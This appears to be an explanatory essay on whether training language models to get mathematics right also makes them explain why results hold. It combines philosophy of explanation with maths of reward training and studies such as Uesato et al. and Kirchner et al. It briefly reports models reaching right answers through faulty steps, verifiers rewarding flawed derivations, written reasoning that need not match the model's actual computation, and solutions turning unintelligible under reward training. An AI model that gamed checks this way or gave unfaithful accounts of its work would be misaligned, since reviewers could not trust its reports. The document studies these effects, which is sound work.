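# Do AI systems trained to get mathematics right also explain why it is true?

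## Correctness, proof and explanation

Companies that build large language models train them in mathematics mostly by rewarding right answers and accepted proofs, which are easy to check. But mathematicians often want a proof to show not only that a theorem holds but also why it holds, what it depends on and what else follows from the same ideas. Whether training for correctness also produces explanation depends partly on what counts as an explanation in mathematics, which philosophers have debated since Aristotle.

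### What a check certifies

A proof is an argument that derives a statement from assumptions by logical steps, so that anyone who accepts the assumptions has to accept the conclusion. It must cover every case the statement covers, so giving examples is not enough, however many there are. Most mathematicians write their proofs in prose mixed with symbols and leave out whatever they expect the reader to fill in. Other mathematicians then check the proofs for gaps.

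Lean is a programming language in which a computer, rather than a human reader, checks proofs. A user states a theorem in Lean and writes out a proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that every step obeys fixed rules. A proof written this way is called a Lean formalization. If it passes, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but that statement may not be the one the user meant. For instance, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and the language defines 0 − 1 as 0. A user who adds up 2k − 1 for k from 0 to n in natural numbers can therefore prove that the total is n². The same formula is false over the integers, where the term for k = 0 is −1, but the kernel accepts the natural-number proof even if the user meant the integers.

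A model first learns to predict text from books, papers and web pages. To train it in mathematics, developers then usually have it write many attempts at a problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs each Lean proof through the kernel, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the successful attempts more likely. This is a correctness reward, a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer or the whole proof passes a check. The chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before its final answer, is not itself scored. Some developers instead use a proof-grading reward, in which a grader, often another model, scores the steps of a written proof as well as its conclusion.

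Suppose someone asks a model for the sum of the first thousand odd numbers, which is 1,000,000. The model may get the answer by recalling a formula, adding the thousand terms, guessing the pattern from the first few totals (1, 4, 9 and 16), or working out why the totals are always squares. A reward for correctness is the same in every case, so training on that reward can favor one method over another only because it succeeds more often.

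### The sum of the odd numbers

The general fact is that the first n odd numbers add up to n²:

1 + 3 + 5 + ... + (2n − 1) = n².

The textbook proof uses mathematical induction, which means proving a statement for 1 and then proving that whenever it holds for a number k, it also holds for k + 1. For n = 1 the sum is 1, which is 1². If the first k odd numbers add up to k², then adding the next odd number, 2k + 1, gives k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)². So the formula holds for every positive whole number.

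The other proof divides a square of n by n cells into layers, starting from one corner. The first layer is the corner cell. An L-shaped layer of 3 cells around it completes a 2 by 2 square, and an L of 5 cells around that completes a 3 by 3 square. The kth layer has 2k − 1 cells, because each of its two arms has k cells and they share the one at the bend. The n layers fill the square without overlapping, so their sizes add up to n².

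Both proofs are correct. Both are legible too, meaning that a reader can easily follow and check them, and the induction is if anything the easier to check, since each step is a line of school algebra. The difference comes out when the reader tries to go further. Take a cube of n by n by n cells and build it up from one corner in the same way. Each layer is now a shell made of three square faces with k² cells apiece. The faces meet in pairs along three edges of k cells, and all three meet in one cell, so the shell has 3k² − 3k + 1 cells. For k = 1, 2, 3 that gives 1, 7 and 19, and therefore

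1 + 7 + 19 + ... + (3n² − 3n + 1) = n³.

The first three terms, 1, 7 and 19, do add up to 27. In four dimensions, where nobody can draw the layers, the same count gives 1, 15, 65 and so on, and the first n terms add up to n⁴. The induction for odd numbers wouldn't lead a reader to 7 and 19. An induction can prove the cube formula in two lines, but only after somebody has supplied those numbers.

The contrast between the two proofs is real but easy to exaggerate. The step k² + (2k + 1) = (k + 1)² expresses the addition of one layer in algebra, and a practised reader may see the layer in it and go on to think of (k + 1)³ − k³. The two proofs are logically similar, but the layered proof adds an object, a square growing out from its corner. The result visibly depends on this object, which carries over to cubes. The structure behind a result consists of objects, symmetries and relations like this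 one. An explanatory proof shows why a statement is true, so that a reader can say what the statement depends on and extend it.

A piece of mathematics can also have one of correctness, legibility and explanation without another. A table of the totals 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 is easy to read but does not prove what the sixth total is. A Lean version of the induction can be a few lines long, with one line calling a built-in procedure for algebra. The kernel accepts it, but a reader who does not know Lean will understand little of it. The drawing of the layers, without any text, explains a good deal, but many teachers would not accept it as a proof.

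People also disagree about which of the two proofs explains more. Lange (2009), in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, quotes the philosopher James Robert Brown on this sum. Brown thought the induction was probably more explanatory than the picture, because the step from n to n + 1 characterizes the natural numbers better than anything else does. Gila Hanna, who works on the teaching of proof, took the opposite view of inductions in general. Lange also mentions a few psychological studies in which students tended to find inductive proofs inadequate as explanations. Since intuitions differ this much even on a simple example, judging whether a machine's proof explains anything requires some account of what explaining is.

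### What philosophers have counted as explanation

Aristotle distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) traces the distinction from him to the present. In late antiquity, the commentator Proclus objected to Euclid's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, which extends one side and uses the exterior angle. Proclus argued that the angles would have that sum even if nobody had extended the side, so the exterior angle was a sign of the fact and not its cause.

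Mark Steiner began the modern debate in 1978 with the idea of a characterizing property. *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics* (Weber and Verhoeven, 2002) describes this as a property that one entity or structure has and the others in its family lack. An explanatory proof refers to such a property of something in the theorem and makes it evident that the result depends on it. Steiner also required that the proof generalize, so that changing the property and adjusting the proof to match should yield a new theorem. The proof by layers does well by this standard, because replacing the square with a cube and changing the count of cells to match gives the formula for n³.

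Steiner's criterion is hard to apply because he left the word "family" undefined. With enough freedom in choosing the family, a determined reader can find a characterizing property in almost any proof, or fail to find one in a proof that specialists admire. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu gave an example of the second problem from real analysis, a proof that mathematicians recognized as explanatory but that did not fit Steiner's criterion. Michael Resnik and David Kushner were more sceptical and held that whether a proof explains depends on the context in which somebody asks.

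Philip Kitcher held that whether an argument explains depends on the whole body of knowledge it belongs to. On his account, people understand more when they can derive many conclusions from few patterns of argument, provided the patterns are stringent enough that not just anything fits them. An argument is explanatory if it belongs to the set of arguments that best systematizes what a community accepts. Counting cells layer by layer is a small example of such a pattern, since it works for squares, cubes and every higher power.

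Hafner and Mancosu tested this theory as well, on a subject where a mathematician had said plainly which proofs he thought explanatory. Real closed fields are number systems that share the algebraic behaviour of the real numbers. Some theorems allow a mathematician to prove a statement for the real numbers, by any means, and then transfer it to all other real closed fields. Gregory Brumfiel refused to use such proofs in his book on the subject. He granted that they might establish a result but denied that they explain it, except for the real numbers themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kitcher's criterion gives verdicts on these methods that conflict with the judgement of practitioners. This can happen because an all-purpose method that settles many questions scores well on economy whether or not it sheds light on any of them. The objection has some force for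 machine mathematics, where all-purpose methods that settle questions are much of what developers want.

Marc Lange begins from what strikes people about a theorem. He set out the view in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014) and developed its connection with beauty two years later. Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, takes one example from a calculator keyboard. Pick any row, column or main diagonal of the keys 1 to 9, read its three digits forwards and then backwards, and the result is a six-digit number such as 123321 or 951159. There are sixteen of these, and 37 divides them all. One can prove this with sixteen divisions, and be left thinking it a coincidence. Or one can notice that the three digits always form an arithmetic progression a, a + d, a + 2d. The number is then

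111111a + 12210d = 1221(91a + 10d),

and 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37. What strikes people about the result is that all the numbers share a divisor, and this proof traces the shared divisor to something else that they share. It also reaches beyond the keyboard. The digits 1, 3 and 5 do not lie in a line on a calculator, but they are evenly spaced, so 37 must divide 135531 (it does, 3,663 times). The sixteen divisions give no hint of that.

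Another of his examples comes from the mathematician Paul Zeitz. A machine picks a number p at random between 0 and 1, and a coin built to land heads with probability p is tossed 2,000 times. The chance of exactly 1,000 heads is 1/2001, as is the chance of any other number of heads from 0 to 2,000. A direct proof writes the chance as an integral and integrates by parts repeatedly until nearly everything cancels. Zeitz complained that this produced the value "magically". He prefers an argument that replaces each toss with a new number drawn by the same machine, which counts as heads if it falls below p. The number of heads is then the number of later draws that fall below the first. Since all 2,001 numbers are drawn in the same way, the first is equally likely to hold any rank from smallest to largest. This symmetry explains why every number of heads has the same chance, 1/2001.

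For Lange, an explanatory proof exploits a feature of the problem that is of the same kind as the feature that stands out in the result. The odd-number formula fits this account because what stands out is that the total is a perfect square, and the layers form an actual square. Otávio Bueno and Vivanco have questioned one of his central cases. Lange explains why the non-real roots of a real polynomial come in pairs by pointing out that complex arithmetic stays the same when i and −i are swapped, but they doubt that this is a symmetry at all. Another worry is that Lange's distinction depends on salience. He holds that when nothing about a theorem stands out, there is no difference between proofs that explain it and proofs that merely establish it, and what stands out can vary from person to person.

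His argument against induction assumes much less, only that mathematical explanations cannot be circular. An induction proving the formula for the sum of the first n odd numbers can start from 5 as well as from 1, since 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25 = 5². The step up from k adds 2k + 1, as before, and the step down subtracts 2k − 1, because k² − (2k − 1) = (k − 1)². Together these steps prove the formula for every n. If the ordinary induction explains the formula, then the case n = 1 helps to explain the case n = 5, and if the induction from 5 explains it, then the case n = 5 helps to explain the case n = 1. Lange argues that because the two proofs differ only in where they start, they explain the formula equally well or not at all. If both explained it, the explanations would be circular, so neither does.

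Baker (2010), in *Mathematical induction and explanation*, replies that the two inductions differ in more than that. The induction from 5 needs a downward step, so it has three parts instead of two, and it splits the numbers into more separate cases. Every induction on the natural numbers needs a base case and an upward step, and Baker shows that only the ordinary version needs nothing else, which makes the downward step surplus. He compares it to a stock example of bad explanation, that salt dissolved because the water was hexed. Dougherty (2017), in *What inductive explanations could not be*, avoids the circularity differently, by arguing that the two inductions are a single explanation presented in two ways.

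Baker says that he is attacking the argument, not its conclusion, and the conclusion keeps some of its force, because the fact that a proof from 1 is leaner doesn't show that the case n = 1 is in any way responsible for the others. Lange concedes in a footnote that the inductive step alone might explain why a formula holds either for all numbers or for none, which seems closer to the truth about this example. For the odd numbers, that step adds a layer, so if the induction has an explanatory part, it is the part that the picture shows.

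Other philosophers define an explanation as whatever produces understanding in a reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, who draw on the psychology of memory. On their view, an explanatory proof is likely to direct attention to the part that matters conceptually, organize old and new information into a coherent whole, and avoid overloading the reader's working memory. An advantage of this account is that one can test on people whether a proof explains. A drawback is that a proof may explain a theorem to a specialist but not to a student, and there is then no further fact about whether it explains. The account also makes explanation very similar to legibility, since guiding attention and sparing memory depend largely on how a proof is written up. A well-written induction can do both while the reader learns nothing about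 cubes.

None of these theories has won general agreement, but several lead to the same practical demand, that readers of an explanatory proof should be able to apply its reasoning to new cases. Steiner asks for altered proofs of altered theorems, Kitcher asks for patterns that recur, and Lange's proof about the calculator also covers digits that do not form a line on any calculator. The definition of an explanatory proof given above, in terms of what a reader can say and extend, rests on this shared demand. However, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Lange have both argued that being able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different does not correspond to explanatory power in mathematics. The definition is therefore a working one, chosen because people can apply it to a text without first settling the philosophy.

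### Understanding as the aim

The geometer William Thurston made the best-known statement among mathematicians that proofs exist for the sake of understanding. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, he argues that mathematicians find ways for people to understand and think about mathematics. He discusses the four-colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it with a massive computer calculation, and a controversy followed. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof, and that people who believed the theorem still wanted to understand it.

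Thurston's other evidence comes from his own early career. As a young man he proved dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in a conventional, forbidding style that assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field, and graduate students stopped entering it. Thurston blamed the difficulty of learning from his papers and a system of credit that left newcomers little to gain, not a lack of interesting questions. Correct theorems can therefore leave a subject worse off when nobody explains them, even when humans write the proofs. He also called formal proofs out of reach and mostly irrelevant for the time being, though Lean has since made them feasible.

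*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote Thurston's essay without mentioning what prompted it. Thurston was defending himself against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized speculative mathematics and used his work as an example of a great insight whose full proof never appeared in print. Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician as able as Thurston should be careful about generalizing from what satisfied him to what others need. This is a fair point, because an insight that only its author can verify is of limited use to everyone else. Reading Thurston's essay alone makes it easy to underrate the value of the checking that a correctness reward encourages.

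### How often mathematicians discuss explanation

Steiner thought that mathematicians "routinely" distinguish explanatory proofs from other proofs, while Resnik and Kushner thought that mathematicians "rarely" describe themselves as explaining anything. Counting the word "explain" in research papers does not settle the dispute, because authors also explain notation, terminology and how to carry out a calculation.

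In *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice*, D'Alessandro (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro search 5,000 mathematics papers, randomly sampled from a public preprint server, for passages in which authors go beyond establishing a result and try to say why it holds. Gemini read the papers in batches of 25. Its first pass included far too much, such as passages that merely called something instructive or mentioned a link between two theories. A second, stricter pass left about 1,250 passages from about 735 papers. D'Alessandro judged roughly a fifth of these passages to be clear cases, three fifths borderline and a fifth poor. If the papers divide as the passages do, about 3 per cent of the sample contains a clear claim about explanation, and about 12 per cent contains something at least borderline.

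Both percentages are rough because they rest on one philosopher's estimate of quality and on the assumption that papers and passages divide in the same way. D'Alessandro expects the true figures to be somewhat higher because the model will have missed some cases. Fields differed somewhat. Combinatorics supplied about a fifth more passages than its share of the papers would predict, while probability and statistics, with only a small number of papers, supplied about a quarter fewer. In some of the clearest passages, mathematicians admit that they have not found an explanation. The geometers Igor Dolgachev and JongHae Keum, for example, write that they still don't know why a certain famous lattice plays a part in their results.

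D'Alessandro finds the low numbers unsurprising, since much research consists of routine variation and calculation where little besides accuracy matters. The figures count talk about explanation, and a proof can explain why a theorem is true without its author saying so. Still, they give a useful baseline for machine-written papers. A machine-written paper that does not discuss why its theorem is true resembles most human papers in that respect, so this omission alone is weak evidence of a defect in the machine.

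### Three questions in place of one

To ask whether a model trained on correctness explains mathematics is to ask at least three things, and the answers may differ:

- Does the model use structure to find the solution?
- Does it state that structure unasked?
- Can it state the structure when someone asks?

A model that gives 1,000,000 as the sum of the first thousand odd numbers may have computed it in a way that corresponds to a square growing as each odd number is added, or it may have stored the formula. Its written proof doesn't show which, because a model can reach an answer one way and then write a standard induction proof for it. To find out which method the model used, researchers have to examine the network itself or test how the model's success changes when they change the problem.

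A model that proves the formula by induction may know more about why it is true than it wrote. Most people told to prove the formula would write the induction, even if they knew the explanation by layers well. Thurston describes mathematicians who convey in two minutes of talk and gesture ideas that are hard to find in their papers.

The remaining question can be tested by asking the model to explain why the sum of the first n odd numbers is a square, and to find the matching fact for cubes. A good answer about odd numbers would prove little, because the layered square is a standard classroom picture that the model has surely met in its training text. With a theorem that nobody has proved before, the model has no such picture to repeat. If it can then state the structure when asked but does not volunteer it, users only need to ask. If it relied on structure that it cannot state, readers have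 a correct proof but must find the reason for it themselves.

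## What the training objective predicts

A correctness reward is the same for an explanatory proof as for an opaque one, but training can still change the ratio between them. Whether it does depends on how the training procedure shifts probability from wrong outputs to correct ones, and two common versions of the procedure lead to different ratios.

As an illustration, suppose that before reward training, 2 per cent of a model's attempts to prove a given theorem are correct and explanatory, 8 per cent are correct but opaque, and 90 per cent are wrong. Explanatory proofs then make up 20 per cent of the correct ones.

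### A penalty for drifting from the reference model

Developers often combine the reward with a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the reference model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training produces the text y, and π_ref(y) for the probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the texts that the model in training writes, and it is zero when the two models agree. Training then aims to maximize

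average reward − β × KL divergence,

where the reward r(y) is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

To find the best mix, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one text to another. A little more probability on y adds r(y) to the average reward and costs β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) in penalty, per unit moved. At the optimum no move helps, so the gain minus the cost must be the same for every text. Solving for π(y) gives

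π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains the same derivation in a few lines of calculus. The reference model's probability for each text is multiplied by exp(1/β) if the text is accepted and by 1 if it is rejected, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Two accepted proofs are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model.

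In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calculates that a model that starts at 10 per cent correct needs a β of about 0.23 to reach 90 per cent. The weight of each correct proof is then multiplied by exp(1/β), which is 81. In the example, explanatory proofs go from a weight of 2 to 162 and opaque ones from 8 to 648, while wrong attempts stay at 90. The total is 900, so 18 per cent of attempts are now explanatory, 72 per cent opaque and 10 per cent wrong. The ratio of explanatory to opaque proofs is still 1 to 4. A user would get nine times as many explanatory proofs, but only because the model is right nine times as often.

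"Correct" here means accepted by the check. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that equal rewards do not show that two responses are equally correct. If the check covers only the final answer, a faulty derivation that ends in the right number also gains the factor of 81.

### Dropping the penalty

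Some developers leave the penalty out, arguing that it constrains a model too much when chains of thought are long. Training then maximizes only the success rate J, the probability that an attempt is correct. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that every mix of only correct proofs reaches the maximum, J = 1. The proofs can be all explanatory, all opaque or anything in between. The mix the model ends up with therefore depends on the path training takes.

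A simple model of that path gives each possible text i its own adjustable score z_i and turns scores into probabilities by the softmax rule: π_i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all texts. Gradient ascent raises each score in proportion to its effect on J, which works out as

dz_i/dt = π_i(r_i − J).

The factor π_i appears because changing the score of a text that the model hardly ever writes hardly changes J. Since log(π₁/π₂) equals z₁ − z₂, two correct proofs satisfy

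d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − J).

The right-hand side is positive whenever the first proof is the more common one and some attempts still fail, so the ratio of the more common proof to the rarer one increases. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for arbitrary rewards. They add that KL penalties do not change the equation as long as the objective remains expected reward. However, subtracting a penalty changes the objective, and the optimum of the penalized objective keeps the original ratio.

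In the example, the log-ratio of opaque to explanatory proofs starts to grow at 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054 per unit of training time, and it grows faster as the gap opens. The rest can be calculated exactly if each of the three kinds of attempt counts as a single text, because the sum of the three scores and the difference between exp(−z) for the explanatory proof and exp(−z) for the opaque one both stay constant. When 90 per cent of attempts are correct, opaque proofs outnumber explanatory ones about 27 to 1, and explanatory proofs are 3 per cent of all attempts, compared with 18 per cent at the same success rate under the penalty. With further training their share goes to zero. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) describes this winner-take-all limit for the case where one kind of correct answer starts strictly ahead. In its experiments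 with one small model, the variety among correct answers fell in 14 of 15 comparisons.

Real training uses a limited number of attempts at each problem, so chance affects which kinds of proof are reinforced. With 16 attempts, a kind of proof that has a 2 per cent chance per attempt appears at least once in about 28 per cent of batches. At 0.2 per cent, it appears in about 3 per cent, and in the rest it gets no reinforcement while competing kinds of proof do. Lochab and colleagues also show that even when all correct answers start out equally likely, one that happens to come up more often in early batches can come to dominate.

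This happens because each text's update is multiplied by its own frequency, π_i. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) contrasts this with training a model to imitate fixed examples, where the multiplier is absent. Sinha and colleagues cancel the multiplier by dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome, which makes equally rewarded outcomes equally common. Applying this to the two kinds of correct proof would raise the share of explanatory proofs from 20 to 50 per cent without any reward for explanation. But the procedure would have to tell the two kinds apart to count them, which an ordinary proof checker cannot do.

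The equation is about single texts, and a model almost never writes the same long proof twice. Applying it to kinds of proof requires assuming that texts of the same kind become more or less likely together. Lochab and colleagues assume this when they let each item stand for a cluster of solutions with one underlying strategy. If the assumption fails, the result can reverse. Suppose the opaque 8 per cent consists of eight unrelated proofs at 1 per cent each, while the explanatory 2 per cent is a single proof. The explanatory proof is then the most common correct text and gains on all the others.

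Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, offer some support for the assumption. They took a small model's correct solutions to competition-style problems and had a second model sort them by method. They then calculated how a training step on one solution would change the probability of another. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different methods, which had little or negative effect on each other.

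### A reward for explanation

Suppose a grader gives each proof a score e(y) for how well it explains, and developers add λe(y) to the reward while keeping the penalty. The optimum becomes proportional to π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) + λe(y))/β). For two correct proofs whose explanation scores differ by Δe, the new term multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(λΔe/β).

If λΔe/β = 2, the multiplier is about 7.4. The ratio of explanatory to non-explanatory correct proofs then rises from 1:4 to 7.4:4, which raises the explanatory share from 20 to about 65 per cent. With β = 0.23, as before, this requires a bonus λΔe of 0.46, less than half the reward for being correct. A bonus of 0.32 would give an even split.

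Because the effect is exponential, small differences in reward matter a good deal. Huang and colleagues prove that, in general, when the gap in reward between the best strategy and the next is large enough relative to β, nearly all the probability goes to the best one despite the penalty. Differences in reward that have nothing to do with explanation matter too. For example, a deduction for length would make explanatory proofs less likely if they tend to be longer. The multiplier also applies to whatever the grader scores as explanation, so if it scores polish that way, training will produce polished proofs whether or not they explain anything.

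### What the equations leave out

The result about preserved ratios assumes that the network can represent any mix of outputs and that training finds the best one. Dymetman argues that neither holds for real language models, which can easily concentrate on a few correct outputs but can't easily reproduce a whole distribution. His example uses strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A string passes if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 strings. He then limits the model so that its last symbol can depend only on the middle one, which makes the ideal mix impossible to represent. With β at 0.1, this model puts 97 per cent of its output on the single string 000, although other settings of the same model come much closer to the ideal mix.

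Larger experiments also found that the penalty protects variety less well than the formula suggests. *ARMOR* (2026) measured the divergence between the trained and reference models in both directions. Raising β sharply reduced the divergence in the direction that training penalizes, but the divergence in the other direction fell much more slowly. This second divergence is large when the trained model has dropped answers that the reference model would write. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different penalty to preserve the mix of correct answers, and reports that in a controlled problem the alternatives either lost correctness or strayed further from the reference mix. An ideal procedure would therefore preserve the ratio, and actual training probably lies somewhere between that result and the collapse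 described by the equation without a penalty.

That equation is also simplified. d'Aliberti and colleagues say that theirs omits penalties, the finite size of training steps and the limits developers place on them, the details of the optimizer, and the sharing of parameters between different outputs. In practice, the more common kind does not always come to dominate. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained a small model that began with 62 per cent of its answers in one format and 28 per cent in another, and it soon settled on the rarer format. When they doubled the amount of the more common format in its earlier training, the starting mix was similar, but the more common format came to dominate. The formats also differed in accuracy, but accuracy and frequency together still don't explain both outcomes.

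Both calculations also concern a single prompt, so a shrinking share of explanatory proofs in reply to "prove this" does not show that the model can no longer explain the theorem. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) notes that a softmax model generally still assigns some probability to outputs that training has suppressed. A request to explain why the theorem holds is also a different prompt, with a different mix of answers.

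### Why structure might arise anyway

The most important omission is probably parameter sharing. A network uses the same parameters across problems instead of keeping a separate score for every proof of every theorem, so a training step on one problem changes its behaviour on others, and an idea that helps with many problems is rewarded on all of them.

The softmax model gives a rough estimate of how much sharing an idea across problems could matter. Suppose a training set has n problems, each with the same mix of 2 per cent explanatory proofs, 8 per cent opaque proofs and 90 per cent failures. Each opaque proof relies on a trick that works for only one problem, while all the explanatory proofs rely on one idea with a shared score. Training on each problem raises the shared score at a rate of 0.02 × 0.9, so it rises at 0.018n in total. Each trick's score rises at 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072. With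 more than four problems, the idea's score rises faster than each trick's, which reverses the result for a single problem. With a hundred problems, it rises 25 times as fast.

It is uncertain how far real networks behave like this. Huang and colleagues define their strategies separately for each problem, whereas the argument from reuse depends on the same kind of reinforcement between different problems. Zhao and colleagues found that reward training on grade-school problems improved results on harder competition problems. Reusing ideas would have this effect, but so would more practice in a reliable way of laying out calculations.

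Hard problems may also be solvable only by using their structure. A model can add up the first thousand odd numbers one by one, but not the first 10¹⁰⁰, for which it needs the formula n². If structure is the only way to reach a solution, all the correct attempts that training can reinforce use it. But a model can guess n² from the first few totals and, if it has to prove the guess, use the textbook induction. So even a problem far too large for direct calculation may not require the layered square.

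The reference model learned to write from textbooks, lectures and discussions by people who were often trying to explain. With the penalty in place, training should preserve whatever habit of explaining the reference model picked up from them. That habit may not be strong in research mathematics, where D'Alessandro roughly estimates that about 3 per cent of papers make clear claims about explanation.

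Researchers also disagree about whether reward training gives models new abilities or only makes them choose more reliably among things they could already do. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on both sides. The gap between trained models and their reference models often shrinks when both get the same number of attempts, which suggests that training improves selection. But some studies of long training runs report solutions that nobody obtained by sampling the reference model. If training mainly improves selection, it can spread only ideas that already appear in the reference model's own attempts. The dispute is mainly about correct answers, however, and Tu and colleagues warn that even a valid written chain of reasoning need not match the computation behind it.

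### Why structure may not reach the reader

Even if training favours structure, the model may use that structure to find a proof and then leave it out of the write-up. Suppose that thinking about a growing square makes a model more likely to solve problems about sums, so training makes that kind of thinking more common. Once the model has found the formula, an induction and a proof by layers still earn the same reward, so the earlier results about two correct proofs also apply to the choice between write-ups. With the penalty, training leaves the odds between them unchanged. Without it, training favours whichever was already more common, which for this formula is probably the induction.

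Enough computation can also replace insight. If an opaque search succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 16 attempts will find a solution less than 2 per cent of the time, but 5,000 will find one more than 99 per cent of the time. Developers who can run 5,000 attempts can then train on the successes, which makes the opaque search more common. The claim that some problems can be solved only by using their structure therefore holds only for a given amount of computation. Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem is an earlier example of calculation replacing insight.

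The last and most serious objection is that reuse favours general methods, which do not always explain. In school geometry, placing a figure on coordinate axes and working through the algebra solves a huge range of problems but often hides the reason for the result. Training on many such problems would reinforce the use of coordinates at least as strongly as any geometric idea. Kitcher's theory of explanation faced the same difficulty. The objection is serious because it applies even if shared parameters favour ideas that carry over between problems, since those ideas need not be explanatory.

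### What each side predicts

The disagreement leads to different expectations about things that researchers can measure.

| Measurement | If correctness rewards do not favour explanation | If structure arises anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs of the same theorems before and after reward training | The explanatory share stays level, or falls where the penalty is weak and opaque proofs started ahead | The explanatory share rises |
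| Training on problems that share an idea, compared with unrelated problems | Success may carry over, but correct proofs explain no more often | Success carries over to problems that look different but use the same idea, and more of the proofs state it |
| Harder problems, with the number of attempts fixed | Correct proofs are no more explanatory than on easy problems | Correct proofs are more often explanatory |
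| Many more attempts at each problem | Most of the newly solved problems have opaque proofs | Extra attempts help little until the model finds the right idea |

A result could also fall between the two columns if a model solves altered problems that require the shared idea but still writes bare induction proofs.

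## What correctness rewards do to written reasoning

Researchers who study the text that trained models write have mostly measured whether its steps are valid and whether a reader can follow it. An argument must have both properties to explain why a theorem is true, but it can have both without explaining it.

### Right answers with faulty steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared ways of training one of DeepMind's language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. One version learned from right answers only. It started from five worked examples and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers trained it to imitate every solution that ended in the right number, and repeated the cycle up to five times. Another version learned to imitate solutions that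 people had written. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers picked one at random from those with the most common answer.

Two versions of the model, one trained on answers and one that imitated people, gave about the same number of wrong answers. Reviewers then looked at 200 correctly answered problems from each version and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. The version trained on answers made such a mistake in 19.8 per cent of the problems it answered correctly, compared with 11.4 per cent for the version that imitated people.

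Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model, a separate network that scores solutions. They used it either to pick the best of the 96 solutions or to supply the reward in training. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it, since the rate of faulty steps applies only to right answers.

| Training | Choice among the 96 solutions | Wrong answers (%) | Faulty steps behind right answers (%) | Right answer and sound steps (%) |
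|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 | 61 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 | 69 |
| Human solutions, then right answers | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 | 70 |
| Right answers only | Reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 | 73 |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 | 81 |
| Reward model's scores | Reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 | 81 |
| Human solutions, then reward model's scores | Reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 | 84 |

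The model trained on answers alone answered 76.5 per cent of problems correctly but gave a sound solution to only about 61 per cent, so judging it by its answers would overrate its solutions by about 15 points.

The rates of faulty steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. If a fault counts only when both raters marked one, the rates for the first two rows are 7.9 and 4.8 per cent. If one rater is enough, they are 31.7 and 18.0 per cent. The model trained on answers does worse either way, but not all of its faults were mathematical. In one example, which the researchers picked for being bad, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but between the two steps it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The measure therefore counts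 garbled wording as well as invalid reasoning.

The reward model in the table learned only from final answers, but its scores agreed with human judgements of the steps more often (85 per cent of the time) than with its own training labels (77 per cent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to recognize a sound step more easily than it can learn to work out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

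Sounder steps did not make the models better at unfamiliar problems. On pre-algebra questions from another collection, every version got 60 to 70 per cent wrong, and the kind of training made no noticeable difference. This is weak evidence about structure, since all the models did badly and the researchers scored only the answers, but it does not support the idea that models with more valid steps have learned more that they can apply to new problems.

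### Solutions that readers could not check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect on human readers in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They took a model from the GPT-4 family that had been lightly trained on mathematical text, including derivations by people, and trained it on grade-school problems with a reward for right answers and a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Its accuracy rose substantially. Its solutions also grew longer because it began to solve each question in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

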